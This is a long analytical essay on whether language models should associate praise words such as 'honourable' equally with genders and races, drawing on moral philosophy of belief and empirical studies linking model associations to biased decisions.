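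A defender of equal association can still argue that one half is the guess with the smallest expected error, if the true share of women among honourable people is as likely to be a given amount above one half as the same amount below it. But the best guess is a poor standard for finding fault with a model. If the true share were equally likely to be 40 or 60 per cent, a model at 60 per cent would have an even chance of being exactly right, and HELM would still give it a score of 0.1.

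### The argument from respect

1. Judging a person's character by gender or race wrongs that person, even when the statistics behind the judgement are accurate.
2. A model that associates "honourable" more with one group than another judges people's character by gender or race.
3. Therefore, to avoid this wrong, a model must associate "honourable" equally with every group.

Unlike the other two arguments, this one would still hold if the groups really did differ. Its main support is an example from Basu. Spencer waits tables and believes that a Black diner in his section will tip less than the white diners. He cites studies showing that Black diners tip less on average, and at least one such study exists. Basu supposes that he bears no ill will and has not selected his evidence. She argues that he still seems to wrong the diner, and that the usual explanations don't fully account for this.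 The wrong need not be in his actions, since he may serve everyone equally well. His belief is neither hostile nor inaccurate about the averages. Biased habits of thought around the belief explain only part of the wrong. Basu concludes that a belief can itself wrong someone.

Basu asks readers to grant that Spencer seems to do wrong, and accepts that there is no puzzle for those who won't grant it. Another objection is that people can't choose their beliefs and so can't have duties about them. She replies that it is more plausible that Spencer wrongs the diner than that only voluntary acts can wrong anyone.

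Even if Spencer's belief fits the evidence, he may have needed stronger evidence to justify it. In *Radical moral encroachment*, Basu (2019) argues that the evidence needed to justify a belief can rise with the moral stakes, a view called moral encroachment. Averages might justify a guess about a restaurant's busiest hour without justifying a belief about one Black diner. In *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, Basu separates this view from doxastic wronging, the view that beliefs can wrong people because they are part of our relationships with one another. Premise 1 needs doxastic wronging, because moral encroachment alone only requires stronger evidence, which sufficiently strong statistics might still provide.

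*There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, by David Enoch and Spectre, makes the most direct attack on premise 1. In one of its examples, borrowed from Basu and Mark Schroeder, a recovering alcoholic comes home smelling of wine that a colleague spilled, and their partner concludes that they are drinking again. This hurts, but Enoch and Spectre point out that it would hurt in much the same way if the partner's confidence only rose from 10 to 80 per cent, without becoming outright belief. Moral encroachment is a view about outright belief, and few of its defenders extend it to degrees of confidence, so it can't explain what the two cases have in common.

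On a bolder view, morality can forbid beliefs that the evidence requires. Enoch and Spectre object that nobody can comfortably think "the evidence shows that my friend did it, but I refuse to believe it". The view could also undermine itself, because if accepting it did political harm, people would by its own standard have a moral reason not to believe it.

The point about confidence matters for language models because they work with probabilities. If moral encroachment covers only outright belief, it does not apply to a model that gives "he" a probability of 0.51 and "she" 0.49. But Enoch and Spectre accept that expressing a belief, acting on it, or failing to look for evidence can wrong someone, and a model's output is closer to an expression than to a private belief. Gosepath, too, holds that treating people differently because of gender or race is arbitrary, since nobody is responsible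 for having either. Premise 1 is therefore easier to defend if it concerns what a model writes about people, or what others do to them with its help.

### From one person to an average

Premise 2 treats an association measured over thousands of texts as if it were a judgement about individuals. Enoch and Spectre separate several steps that this runs together. At a party where almost all the guests are white and almost all the staff are not, one can believe:

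1. the statistic about guests and staff;
2. that an arbitrarily chosen non-white person there is unlikely to be a guest;
3. that this particular person is unlikely to be a guest;
4. that this person is not a guest.

They find nothing wrong with believing the statistic on good evidence, and they note that anyone who wants to change the situation has to know the statistic. They also accept at least one reading of the claim about an arbitrary person.

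A model's overall association resembles the statistic in that it summarises many texts and describes no particular person. A historian who knows that old newspapers praised men more often than women wrongs no one by knowing it. But the pattern can wrong someone when it affects what a model writes about them. Suppose a manager asks a model for a reference for Ms Garcia, and the model leaves out "honourable" where it would have included the word for a Mr Garcia with the same record. Ms Garcia then has grounds for complaint. A researcher could detect this by holding the record fixed and changing the name, which is a test of swap invariance.

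Equal association over the whole output doesn't guarantee this kind of respect, because opposite leanings in different kinds of reference could cancel out in the total. It also isn't necessary, since a model that judged every applicant on the record alone could still use "honourable" more often for one gender if the records differed.

Much of what models write is also about invented people, who cannot be wronged. A defender of the argument from respect could reply that if the honourable characters are nearly always men, readers will come to judge real women less favourably. But the argument would then rest on effects on decisions rather than on respect, and it would need evidence.

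### Leanings that favour a disadvantaged group

HELM's score is unsigned, so it counts a lean toward women the same as a lean toward men. This matters in practice because people seem to think better of women than of men in some respects. Alice Eagly and Antonio Mladinic named this the women-are-wonderful effect in 1994, after questionnaires in which American students of both sexes associated more positive traits with women. Reaction-time tests later showed the same preference. In a study of 44 countries, the effect was smaller where the genders were more equal, apparently because people there thought less badly of men. If writers share these attitudes, a model trained on their work may lean toward women on many words of praise, though probably not on all, since "honorable" was typical of descriptions of men in the books that Hoyle and colleagues studied.

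Under the argument from irrelevance, a lean toward women is as much a fault as a lean toward men, because gender is irrelevant in both cases. The presumption of equality is more flexible, since it allows unequal shares when they are justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on equality lists compensation for discrimination, as in affirmative action, among the possible grounds. But affirmative action gives jobs or university places to real people, and it is hard to see whom a model compensates by portraying more of its fictional women as honourable.

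Moral encroachment, as Enoch and Spectre explain it, holds that a history of racial oppression is one of the things that raise the evidence needed to justify a belief. Calling a Black man dishonest would therefore take stronger evidence than calling a white man dishonest, while a favourable description might not carry the same stakes. Someone who accepts this should worry more about some departures from equal association than others, and should want a score whose sign shows the direction of the departure.

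Favourable stereotypes can still do harm. Eagly and Mladinic suggested that people's high opinion of women may come from associating them with nurturing, and other researchers cite this high opinion as an example of benevolent sexism, a kind of prejudice that flatters women. Some hold that the goodwill extends only to women in traditional roles, though others cite evidence that it extends to other women too. Suppose two employees have the same record, and a model praises the woman's kindness and the man's judgement. Every word about her is favourable, but she may lose a promotion to him. A researcher who saw only that the model associates "kind" more with women would miss this harm. To detect it, they would need to compare words for warmth with words for competence.

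Whether favouring one group takes anything from another depends partly on the measure. Shares add up to 100 per cent, so if women's share of the uses of "honourable" rises from 50 to 60 per cent, men's falls to 40. Rates can change independently, so a model that calls 1 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women honourable could start using the word for 1.5 per cent of women without changing how it describes men.

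## Whether unequal associations lead to unequal treatment

The practical case for the equal-association baseline is that a model with unequal associations will treat people unequally when someone uses it to hire, diagnose or judge. If that is true, the baseline is useful whatever one thinks of the moral arguments. Finding stereotypes and unequal decisions in the same model would only weakly support this claim, because something else could cause both. Finding that decisions become more unequal as associations do would be stronger evidence, and finding that changing a model's associations changes its decisions would be stronger still.

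### Stereotypes and verdicts in the same models

A model can stereotype people even when nobody has mentioned their race. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on tweets in African American English and in standard American English. One set contained 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a standard translation, so that "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". The researchers put each tweet into a prompt along the lines of "a person who says this tends to be" and recorded the probability of adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent". For the paired tweets, an adjective's score is the average of

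log [ P(adjective | African American English version) / P(adjective | standard version) ]

A score of zero is a form of swap invariance, with dialect in place of a group word.

The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were also among the top five that people chose for African Americans in studies from 1933 and 1951. When the prompts named race, the adjectives were much more favourable, and for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the top ones were all positive, such as "brilliant". A bias test that relied on the words "Black" and "white" would have missed the negative associations with African American English.

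Hofmann and colleagues then gave the models imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7 per cent of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. In a second experiment, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models chose a death sentence over a life sentence in 27.7 per cent of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 22.8 per cent when it was in standard English. The tweets had nothing to do with any crime, so these differences are hard to defend.

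The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, but they didn't choose between applicants, so this result is closer to an association than to a decision. The result comes from the same kind of score, with occupations in place of adjectives. Occupations that scored 0.1 higher were about 0.8 points less prestigious on a scale from 1 to 9, and the score accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in prestige.

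The main article reports both the models' stereotypes and their verdicts, but it doesn't test whether the models with the strongest stereotypes also gave the harshest verdicts. It therefore doesn't show whether the adjectives could have predicted the verdicts.

### Predicting decisions from associations

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested that link directly. They began with a model that seemed unbiased. On questions from BBQ that didn't contain enough information, GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98 per cent of the time. They then gave it and seven other models a list of words and two labels, such as the names Julia and Ben, and told them to write one label after each word. For a list of wedding and office words, the score is

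share of Julia's words that are about weddings + share of Ben's words that are about offices − 1

If a model assigns all the wedding words to Julia and all the office words to Ben, the score is 1. In one test, GPT-4 labelled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black". The models showed a bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The racial bias was strongest with the label "black" and weaker with African names, perhaps partly because "black" has negative figurative uses unrelated to people.

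The models also made a decision related to each stereotype. For example, a model might write short profiles of Julia and Ben and then suggest who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. The models again favoured the stereotype on average, though less strongly than in the word test. Asking GPT-4 about one person at a time, instead of two, reduced the bias.

Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt to test whether its associations predicted its decisions. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.1 to 3.4). If the odds were even at a score of 0, the chance of a discriminatory decision would be 73 per cent at a score of 1. The association score also predicted decisions better than a score based on OpenAI's embeddings did.

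This is the clearest evidence for a link, but sorting "wedding" under Julia and sending Julia to the wedding workshop are nearly the same task. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the decision task mirrors the word test. Putting both tasks in one prompt may also have strengthened the relationship, since the first answer was already in the model's context when it gave the second.

In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) applied the method to medicine, using ten models and 24 sets of prompts. About 66 per cent of the decisions followed the stereotype, a score of 0.33 on a scale where zero means an even split and 1 means every decision follows the stereotype. The table shows two categories in which associations and decisions diverged.

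| Category | Association score | Decision score |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.56 | 0.12 |

Religion had the highest decision bias of the six categories despite weak associations, and socioeconomic status had the lowest despite strong ones. On health insurance, the association score was at its maximum, but GPT-4o's decisions leaned slightly against the stereotype, with a score of −0.16.

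Jia and colleagues say in their abstract that stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices, but they report the reverse in their results. For DeepSeek-Chat, the odds ratio was 0.055 for gender and 0.166 for race. Taken literally, the gender figure means that a one-point rise in the gender score would cut the chance of a discriminatory decision from 50 to about 5 per cent. They suggest that obvious bias triggers the model's safety training. But the odds ratios would also be below 1 if one of the variables had been coded in reverse, so this part of the study is poor evidence either way.

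They also found that asking GPT-4o to be fair lowered its association scores by 0.26 on average. They measured this only on the word test, so it isn't known whether the model's decisions improved too. However, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found that the training that makes models behave acceptably increased stereotyping in word association tests.

### Embeddings and the programs built on them

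Before chatbots, developers often trained a program for one task with ready-made embeddings as its input. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2020) compared the WEAT scores of embeddings with gaps between groups in such programs' recall (the share of real cases a program finds) and precision (the share of its findings that are correct). The tasks included detecting hate speech and coreference resolution, which means working out whom a word like "she" refers to. Higher WEAT scores went with larger gaps "only in very restricted settings". In many other cases, the correlation was absent or negative. The researchers advise against using WEAT to measure bias in models, but still recommend it for studying human writing.

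The two tests may have disagreed because they covered different words. A WEAT score for career and family words is a poor predictor of how a program handles "carpenter". *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison but computed WEAT with words from the application tests. The correlation was moderate to high for coreference, but slight or absent for hate speech. Some of the embeddings had been altered to change their bias, so the study was closer to an experiment than most research on the question. But with a WEAT score of zero, the coreference program still had a gap of about 0.1 in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.

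Measuring association and application bias on the same dataset can also inflate the correlation between them. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) examined an association score that correlated strongly with application bias when both were computed on the same dataset. When the association score was computed on a different dataset, it accounted for only 2.5 per cent of the variation in application bias. The correlation may have been high because the score partly measured the application's own data.

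In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), a version of WEAT correlated strongly with bias in a task where models predict occupations from biographies, while CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly. The comparison included only five models, too few for even a correlation of 0.85 to be statistically significant.

### People who use a model and people it describes

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that there is no reason to expect a connection in the first place. By fairness they mean that a model works equally well for users from every group. They illustrate their argument with an invented population made up of northerners, easterners, westerners and southerners:

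1. Each group uses four words equally often: a positive one, a neutral one, a negative one, and the name of one other group as an insult. Southerners use "northern" this way.
2. A program that learns from their writing associates "northern" with negative sentiment.
3. A researcher removes the association, so that "northern" no longer counts as negative.
4. The program works no better for northerners, because they never use the word. It works worse for southerners, because it can't recognise their insult.

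Equalising the associations of a group's name would help the group's members as users only if they used the name more often than other people, or differently. Cabello and colleagues call this condition the in-group affinity assumption and give evidence against it. For example, the names of male pop stars are among the phrases most typical of young women on Chinese social media, so changing how a model represents those names would mainly affect young women. Reclaimed slurs are an exception, since members of the group use them differently from outsiders.

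The example shows that a model can have equal associations or equal performance without having both, but a model can also treat people unfairly when they aren't its users. Suppose an employer used the same program to score job references. A reference that mentioned the applicant's northern upbringing would get a lower score, and removing the association would help the applicant. The argument therefore doesn't settle whether associations harm the people a text describes, which is what most defenders of the baseline care about.

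Cabello and colleagues also tested 13 models, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They compared three association scores with two measures of how much better the models predicted one gender's answers in a sentence-completion exercise. They conclude that bias and fairness are uncorrelated, but they report only the sign of each correlation.

The published scores are enough to calculate the size of each correlation, using absolute values for the one association score that is sometimes negative. Five of the six correlations are between −0.15 and 0.19. The sixth, between one version of WEAT and one performance measure, is 0.61, so models with stronger associations tended to have larger gaps on that measure. One correlation of that size among six could be due to chance. But 13 models are too few to establish that associations and performance gaps are independent, because a moderate correlation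 would often go undetected.

### Eleven models as police dispatchers

Researchers can test decisions without measuring associations. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate the urgency of emergency calls on a five-level scale. They wrote 15 pairs of calls that differed in only one detail, such as whether a suspect was a man or a woman, or whether the caller mentioned Islamic dress. They ran each version 30 times per model in both English and Mandarin, collecting 19,800 ratings.

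Six of the pairs described violence in progress, and the detail changed the rating by an average of 0.015 levels. In the other nine, where the right level was less clear, it changed the rating by an average of 0.207 levels. All 34 cases in which a model's average rating moved by half a level or more came from these nine pairs.

The direction of the bias also varied. In English, a sign that the person was Muslim raised the urgency rating of a call about an abandoned bag by 0.385 levels, but lowered the rating of a call about a man loitering near a monument by 0.233. An association between Muslims and danger could explain the first result but not the second. When a caller reported being followed home by a man and described him as Black, the English rating fell by 0.220 levels. The lower rating makes the man less likely to face armed police, but the caller may wait longer for help, so it isn't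 obvious whom this harms.

The race pairs compare "a Black man" with a man whose race the caller doesn't mention, so they can't separate the effect of "Black" from the effect of mentioning race at all. A third version with "a white man" would have helped.

The gap between clear and ambiguous calls may come from how odds convert to probabilities. Suppose a demographic detail multiplies the odds of an urgent rating by 1.5. If the model would otherwise give that rating half the time, the probability rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If the evidence already makes the probability 99 per cent, it rises to only 99.3. The same bias can therefore have a large effect on an ambiguous call and almost none on a clear one.

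The audit shows that recent models still treat people differently, but it can't show whether associations with descriptors would have predicted where those differences occur. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) compares the two and finds that associations don't reliably predict differences in treatment.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they define association and equal treatment differently. The table gives the condition for zero bias on each side. For Cabello and colleagues, it uses the prior-corrected score, one of their three association scores.

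| Study | Association is zero when | Treatment is equal when |
|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | an adjective is equally likely after either dialect | both dialects lead to the same rate of convictions |
| Bai and colleagues | both people's labels go to the same mix of words | the stereotyped choice occurs half the time |
| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues | two lists of words have the same average difference in similarity | a program has equal recall or precision for each group |
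| Cabello and colleagues | an occupation raises the probability of "he" and "she" by the same factor | a model predicts women's and men's answers equally well |

HELM's score measures whether associations are split in equal shares, but none of the association scores in the table does. So even a perfect link between those scores and decisions would not show that equal shares predict fair treatment.

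Unequal treatment also depends on the rule that turns probabilities into decisions. If a model gives Ben a 51 per cent chance of leading the management workshop and Julia a 49 per cent chance, software that always takes the likelier answer will pick Ben every time, while software that draws at random in proportion to the probabilities will pick him 51 per cent of the time. A correlation between association and treatment found with one rule may therefore disappear with another.

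Two tests can disagree even when they cover the same stereotypes. In *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, Felkner, Lim and May (2025) compared two tests based on the same set of hostile stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people. One compared the probabilities a model assigns to paired sentences, as CrowS-Pairs does. In the other, the model judged whether a statement such as "Sarah is pansexual" implies that Sarah lacks moral fibre, where the right answer is that it implies nothing either way. Across six models, each in an original version and two versions trained further to reduce bias, scores on the first test accounted for at most 33 per cent of the variation in scores on the second.

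For one version of BERT, further training on news about LGBTQ+ people reduced the score on the first test from 70.7 to 58.5, where 50 is ideal, but raised the score on the second test from 63.2 to 79.5. A developer who used only the first test would have thought the training had worked. But results on the second test depend on how its answers are turned into a score. Felkner and colleagues tried eight ways of doing this, and only five of the 28 pairs of scores were closely related. They recommend using both kinds of test along with tests of the finished application.

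In *Bias in Language Models: Beyond Trick Tests and Toward RUTEd Evaluation* (2024), Lum and colleagues argue more broadly for tests based on realistic use and tangible effects ("RUTEd"). By that standard, the murder trials decided on a tweet are artificial too, although they measure decisions. A company that wants to know whether its hiring tool is fair would learn more by changing the names on real applications than by measuring how the model associates "honourable" with women and men. Association scores can still help identify topics to test, which is how Bai and colleagues recommend using theirs.

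### Harm without a decision

Hofmann and colleagues distinguish allocational harm, the unfair distribution of things like jobs, from representational harm, which comes from how a model portrays people. Pan, Raj and Zhu define representational harms as "unfair or distorted portrayals of demographic groups" in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*. A collection of stories in which only men are honourable could do this harm even if nobody used the model to make decisions. Weak correlations between associations and decisions therefore don't count against a baseline meant to prevent harmful portrayals.

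A defender who takes this position needs a moral argument that the portrayal is unfair in itself, such as the argument from respect, because there may be no measurable effect to point to. The defender also has to measure something that people see. People don't see the embeddings inside a program, so a high WEAT score is at most indirect evidence of this harm. HELM's score is more relevant because it counts words in text that people could read, but it misses much of what makes a portrayal unfair. The score can be zero even if a model's stories call women honourable for obeying their husbands and men honourable for keeping their word.

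A model can also portray a group favourably and still make decisions that disadvantage its members. In experiments by Hofmann and colleagues, GPT-4 used only favourable adjectives when asked to describe Black Americans, but it convicted defendants more often when they wrote in African American English.

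## What a model would lose by meeting the standard

Critics argue that a model would lose a lot if developers removed its unequal associations, because the associations that carry stereotypes also carry knowledge of the language, of history and of real differences between groups. If the model would lose nothing, developers could remove these associations as a precaution, without waiting for proof that they cause harm.

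### Meaning and prejudice in the same numbers

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove prejudice from embeddings and keep the rest. The method that found white Americans' names closer to pleasant words also found flowers more pleasant than insects, with an effect size of 1.50, and musical instruments more pleasant than weapons, with 1.53. A variant measured how strongly 50 occupation words were associated with women, and the results correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in those occupations who were women. The preference for flowers is harmless, the occupational associations reflect the labour market, and the preference for white people's names is a prejudice, but all three appear in the embeddings as differences in similarity.

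Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argue that a program learns what words mean from how people use them, and that usage contains the regularities of a culture, including the harmful ones. Only the consequences of a regularity make it a prejudice, so a formula that uses only the embeddings can't identify the prejudices. People also disagree about which regularities are prejudices. Embeddings associate mental illness with more unpleasant words than physical illness, and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ask who should decide whether that needs correcting. Whether an association is harmful also depends on the task. A link between men and engineering would be a fault in a program that assesses job applicants, but a researcher would want it in a program that uses old advertisements to estimate who held which jobs.

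They say that "bias is meaning", which seems too strong. Someone learning English who had never met the idea that honour belongs to men could still use "honourable" correctly. But that person would miss other things, such as why "she throws well for a girl" is an insult. A model without these associations would therefore lose some of its knowledge of the people who speak the language, more than its knowledge of definitions. That loss would still matter in a program that has to recognise insults.

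### Knowing a stereotype and applying it

One reply to the argument from meaning is that a model can encode a stereotype without applying it, much as a historian of prejudice can know a stereotype without acting on it. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues largely agree. Under the heading "Awareness is better than blindness", they object that debiasing embeddings changes how a program perceives the world rather than how it acts. They prefer programs that keep the associations but follow explicit rules against acting on them, and they cite an experiment in which people's implicit bias did not predict how well they cooperated with others. The argument from meaning therefore applies only to equal associations inside a model, and a standard could still require equality in what the model writes or decides.

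Tests of association are poor at distinguishing knowledge of a stereotype from its application. A test on embeddings can't do it, because it measures only what the model has stored. A count of words in a model's output comes closer to measuring application, but it doesn't account for what the sentences assert. If a model writes "It is a myth that only men are honourable", a count like HELM's includes one male word and no female word near the adjective, so the sentence gets the maximum bias score of 0.5 even though it rejects the stereotype. To separate knowledge from application, a researcher needs one question about what people believe and one task in which nothing calls for the stereotype.

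Sun and colleagues' experiment on Meta's Llama 3 comes close to this design, except that they asked whether the model itself agreed. In the explicit questions, they asked how far it agreed that "black" was related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In the implicit ones, they asked it to match the same words itself. The table shows how often the answers linked "black" with negative traits, guilt or weapons, before and after alignment, the training that makes a model behave acceptably.

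| | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit questions | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit questions | 64.1% | 91.4% |

The aligned model rejected the stereotype when asked about it and applied it more often when matching words. Sun and colleagues think this happened because the model no longer processed the matching task as being about race. Its internal activity for "black" and "white" in that task resembled its activity for colours. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of those words, the share of stereotyped answers fell to 38.5 per cent. In a smaller version of Llama 3, they replaced the activity for the two words with activity recorded from a phrase about race, and the share fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent.

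This supports the view that awareness works better than blindness, with two reservations. If the model read "black" as a colour, some of the 91.4 per cent may reflect phrases like "a black mood" rather than beliefs about people. Sun and colleagues also treat 50 per cent as the unbiased result for implicit questions, so 71.2 per cent is still well above their standard and 38.5 per cent is below it.

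### A century of adjectives

Social scientists can use unequal associations as evidence. Garg and colleagues used them to study how stereotypes in the United States had changed. They mention "honorable" as a word whose embedding would be close to that of "man", but say their aim is "not to debias".

They took embeddings that other researchers had trained separately on the books and other texts of each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. For each decade, they averaged the vectors of the male group words (m) and of the female group words (f). They then compared the distances from each word w on a list of adjectives or occupations:

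score = Σ ( |w − m| − |w − f| )

A positive score means that the words on the list are closer to women. For race, they used surnames in place of gendered words.

The scores only partly matched the outside records used to check them. In embeddings built from Google News, they accounted for about half the variation in the gender balance of occupations in 2015, and occupations with as many women as men scored close to zero. But in the historical embeddings, even occupations with equal numbers leaned toward men. For 230 adjectives, the scores and people's ratings from 1977 and 1990 shared as little as a tenth of their variation. For stereotypes of Chinese people, changes in student surveys between 1933 and 1969 accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in how the embeddings changed.

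The gender associations of adjectives changed more between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement, than between any other neighbouring decades. From 1960, words for competence, such as "intelligent" and "logical", slowly became more associated with women, at a rate that would have reached equality a little after 2020. Words for physical appearance showed no significant change. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but was no longer in the top 100 by 1990. The adjectives most associated with Asian surnames included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel" in 1910, and "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive" in 1990.

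Embeddings that met the equal-association standard would show none of this. When the group words are gendered pairs, the equal-distance rule of Bolukbasi and colleagues makes |w − m| equal to |w − f| for every neutral adjective, so the score is zero in every decade from 1910 to 1990.

But historians can train embeddings for this purpose, and nobody needs the chatbot that drafts job references to serve as an archive. Garg and colleagues' work is therefore a good reason to leave some models unequalised, but only a weak objection to equalising a particular one. It is a stronger objection for general-purpose models, because people also ask them about the past. A chatbot that summarises how American newspapers described Chinese immigrants in 1910 has to report the word "barbaric" if the newspapers used it.

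### When fairness requires telling groups apart

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, object to the assumption that any difference in how a model treats groups is unfair. They see the pictures of racially diverse Nazis that Google's Gemini produced in February 2024 as a symptom of that assumption. A racially balanced set of such pictures would do well on a test with a uniform reference distribution. In another of their examples, Claude said, falsely, that the American military has the same fitness requirements for men and women.

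Researchers who reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them, including HELM, while ignoring all differences between groups. They then wrote eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same.

Four of the benchmarks are descriptive, so their answers depend on facts. One question asks which item a shop that bans headwear for staff could refuse to let a job applicant wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the cap, because American law requires employers to accommodate religious practice where they reasonably can. The other four benchmarks are normative, so their answers depend on values. One question asks who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party, a member of the Lakota tribe or a white American.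 Wang and colleagues accept that people may reject the values behind these questions, and advise users to choose the benchmarks that suit their purpose.

Difference awareness is the share of the first 1,000 questions on which the model picks the correct group. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of times the model wrongly singles out a group in the other 1,000. If a model picks the right group 600 times and wrongly singles one out 200 times, its difference awareness is 0.6 and its contextual awareness is 600/800, or 0.75. Random guessing gives one third on both scores.

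Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Google's Gemma-2 9B and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on established fairness tests but seldom scored above 0.75 on the new tests. More capable models had higher contextual awareness but not higher difference awareness. Prompts that told models to avoid bias usually lowered difference awareness, even on questions of fact.

The models' answers may have understated their ability to recognise when different treatment is justified. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model facing a hard question about fairness falls back on the easier rule of treating everyone the same. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether the situation justified different treatment before answering. Compared with four other ways of prompting, this gave the highest difference awareness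 in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark on the four normative benchmarks. But supplying the correct decision for the first step didn't always improve the final answer. A higher difference awareness score alone also can't show better judgement, since a model can raise it by singling out groups more often. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that prompts encouraging difference awareness raised it but lowered contextual awareness.

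### Does the objection reach "honourable"?

Wang and colleagues put tests of association in a third category, which they call correlation. One such test compares a model's completions of "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". Nothing in the prompt establishes whether the answer should match the world as it is or as it ought to be, so no completion is wrong. A designer can supply a baseline, but whether the model counts as biased then depends on that baseline. They also point out that a model must have learned the association between women and shopping to identify it as a stereotype. For these reasons they wrote no correlation benchmarks, although they consider such tests useful for finding topics that need investigation.

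HELM's score is a correlation test in this sense, and the objection is stronger for some adjectives than for others. It clearly applies to "oppressed", since a model writing about history could score zero only by omitting part of the historical record or making things up.

The descriptive version of the objection is weak when "honourable" is a judgement of character, because a model that uses the word equally often for each group contradicts no known fact. The objection is stronger when the word is a title. Women could not sit in the House of Commons before 1918, so every "honourable member" in a debate from the 1880s was a man. A model that wrote such a debate with as many honourable ladies as gentlemen would make the same mistake as Gemini.

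The normative version applies to character words, but less directly. In one of the benchmarks, adapted from BBQ, a false assumption counts as more harmful when it matches a stereotype. By that standard, wrongly calling someone dishonourable could do more harm if people already hold that view of the person's group. A model can account for this and still use the word at equal rates. The objection is therefore a reason to weigh some errors more heavily, but not to want unequal praise.

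### Deery and Bailey's dilemma

The objections so far concern what a model would lose. Deery and Bailey (2022), in *The Bias Dilemma*, set that loss against the harm of leaving bias in, and argue that either choice has a moral cost. They distinguish descriptive accuracy, which a camera has when it shows what was in front of it, from normative correctness, which people have when they act as they should. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

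1. A language model is descriptively accurate if it reproduces how people use words.
2. People use words in sexist and racist ways, so an accurate model will produce biased output because it is accurate.
3. If developers leave the bias in, the model spreads it to more people, whose writing may then train further models.
4. If developers take the bias out, they lose accuracy and hide information that could help people to recognise an injustice.
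5. Whichever they choose, something of moral value is lost.

To illustrate the fourth step, they imagine a camera called the iBlur, which blurs anything morally objectionable and so would hide a robber's face from the police. A more realistic case is an image search for "CEO". In 2018, women ran 5 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Showing more women than that might encourage better expectations, but could also conceal the disparity from someone who wanted to correct it.

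The dilemma arises only when the model is already accurate. Deery and Bailey discuss an objection from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who argue that training text leaves out many marginalised people, so models don't reflect how people in general write. If so, a developer can't use accuracy to defend leaving the bias in. Deery and Bailey accept this, but reply that some bias would remain even in a model trained on everything anyone had ever written.

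They propose leaving the model alone and controlling its output, to a degree that depends on the use. They compare this to orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen, which keeps the judges' bias from affecting the result without curing it. If someone says that a wife should be as obedient as a slave, a speech-recognition program has to write down exactly those words. A translation program has little more freedom. A program that captions photographs can choose among many accurate descriptions, so it can avoid the sexist ones. When someone asks a chatbot how obedient a wife should be, nothing justifies the answer "as obedient as a slave."

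HELM's score doesn't distinguish between text based on a source and text the model invents. The score includes summaries, and a faithful summary of an article about an honourable man will contain male words. An equal-association test makes more sense for stories about invented people, where no source determines who is honourable.

One of Deery and Bailey's own examples shows how hard it is to control bias in the output. Since 2018, Google Translate has offered both "he" and "she" for a Turkish sentence that calls someone a doctor without indicating gender. But when they translated "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse" into Turkish and back, the nurse became "she", even though the context made clear that he was a man. Talat and Blodgett (2025), in *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, judge that it is uncertain how effective mitigation is in general, whether developers work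 on the data, the model or the output.

The dilemma is also less severe for "honourable" than for "CEO", because search results for "CEO" can be accurate about the world, while a model's associations with "honourable" can only reflect how people have used the word. Historians need that information, but a manager who asks for a job reference does not, and equal treatment in the reference would barely reduce accuracy.

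### Measuring point and training target

In work on bias, equality can serve as a measuring point or a training target. Researchers can measure how far a model's associations depart from equality without wanting to remove the differences. Developers who use equality as a training target adjust the model toward it. Garg and colleagues used it only as a measuring point, when they estimated how long it would take for words for competence to become equally associated with women and men.

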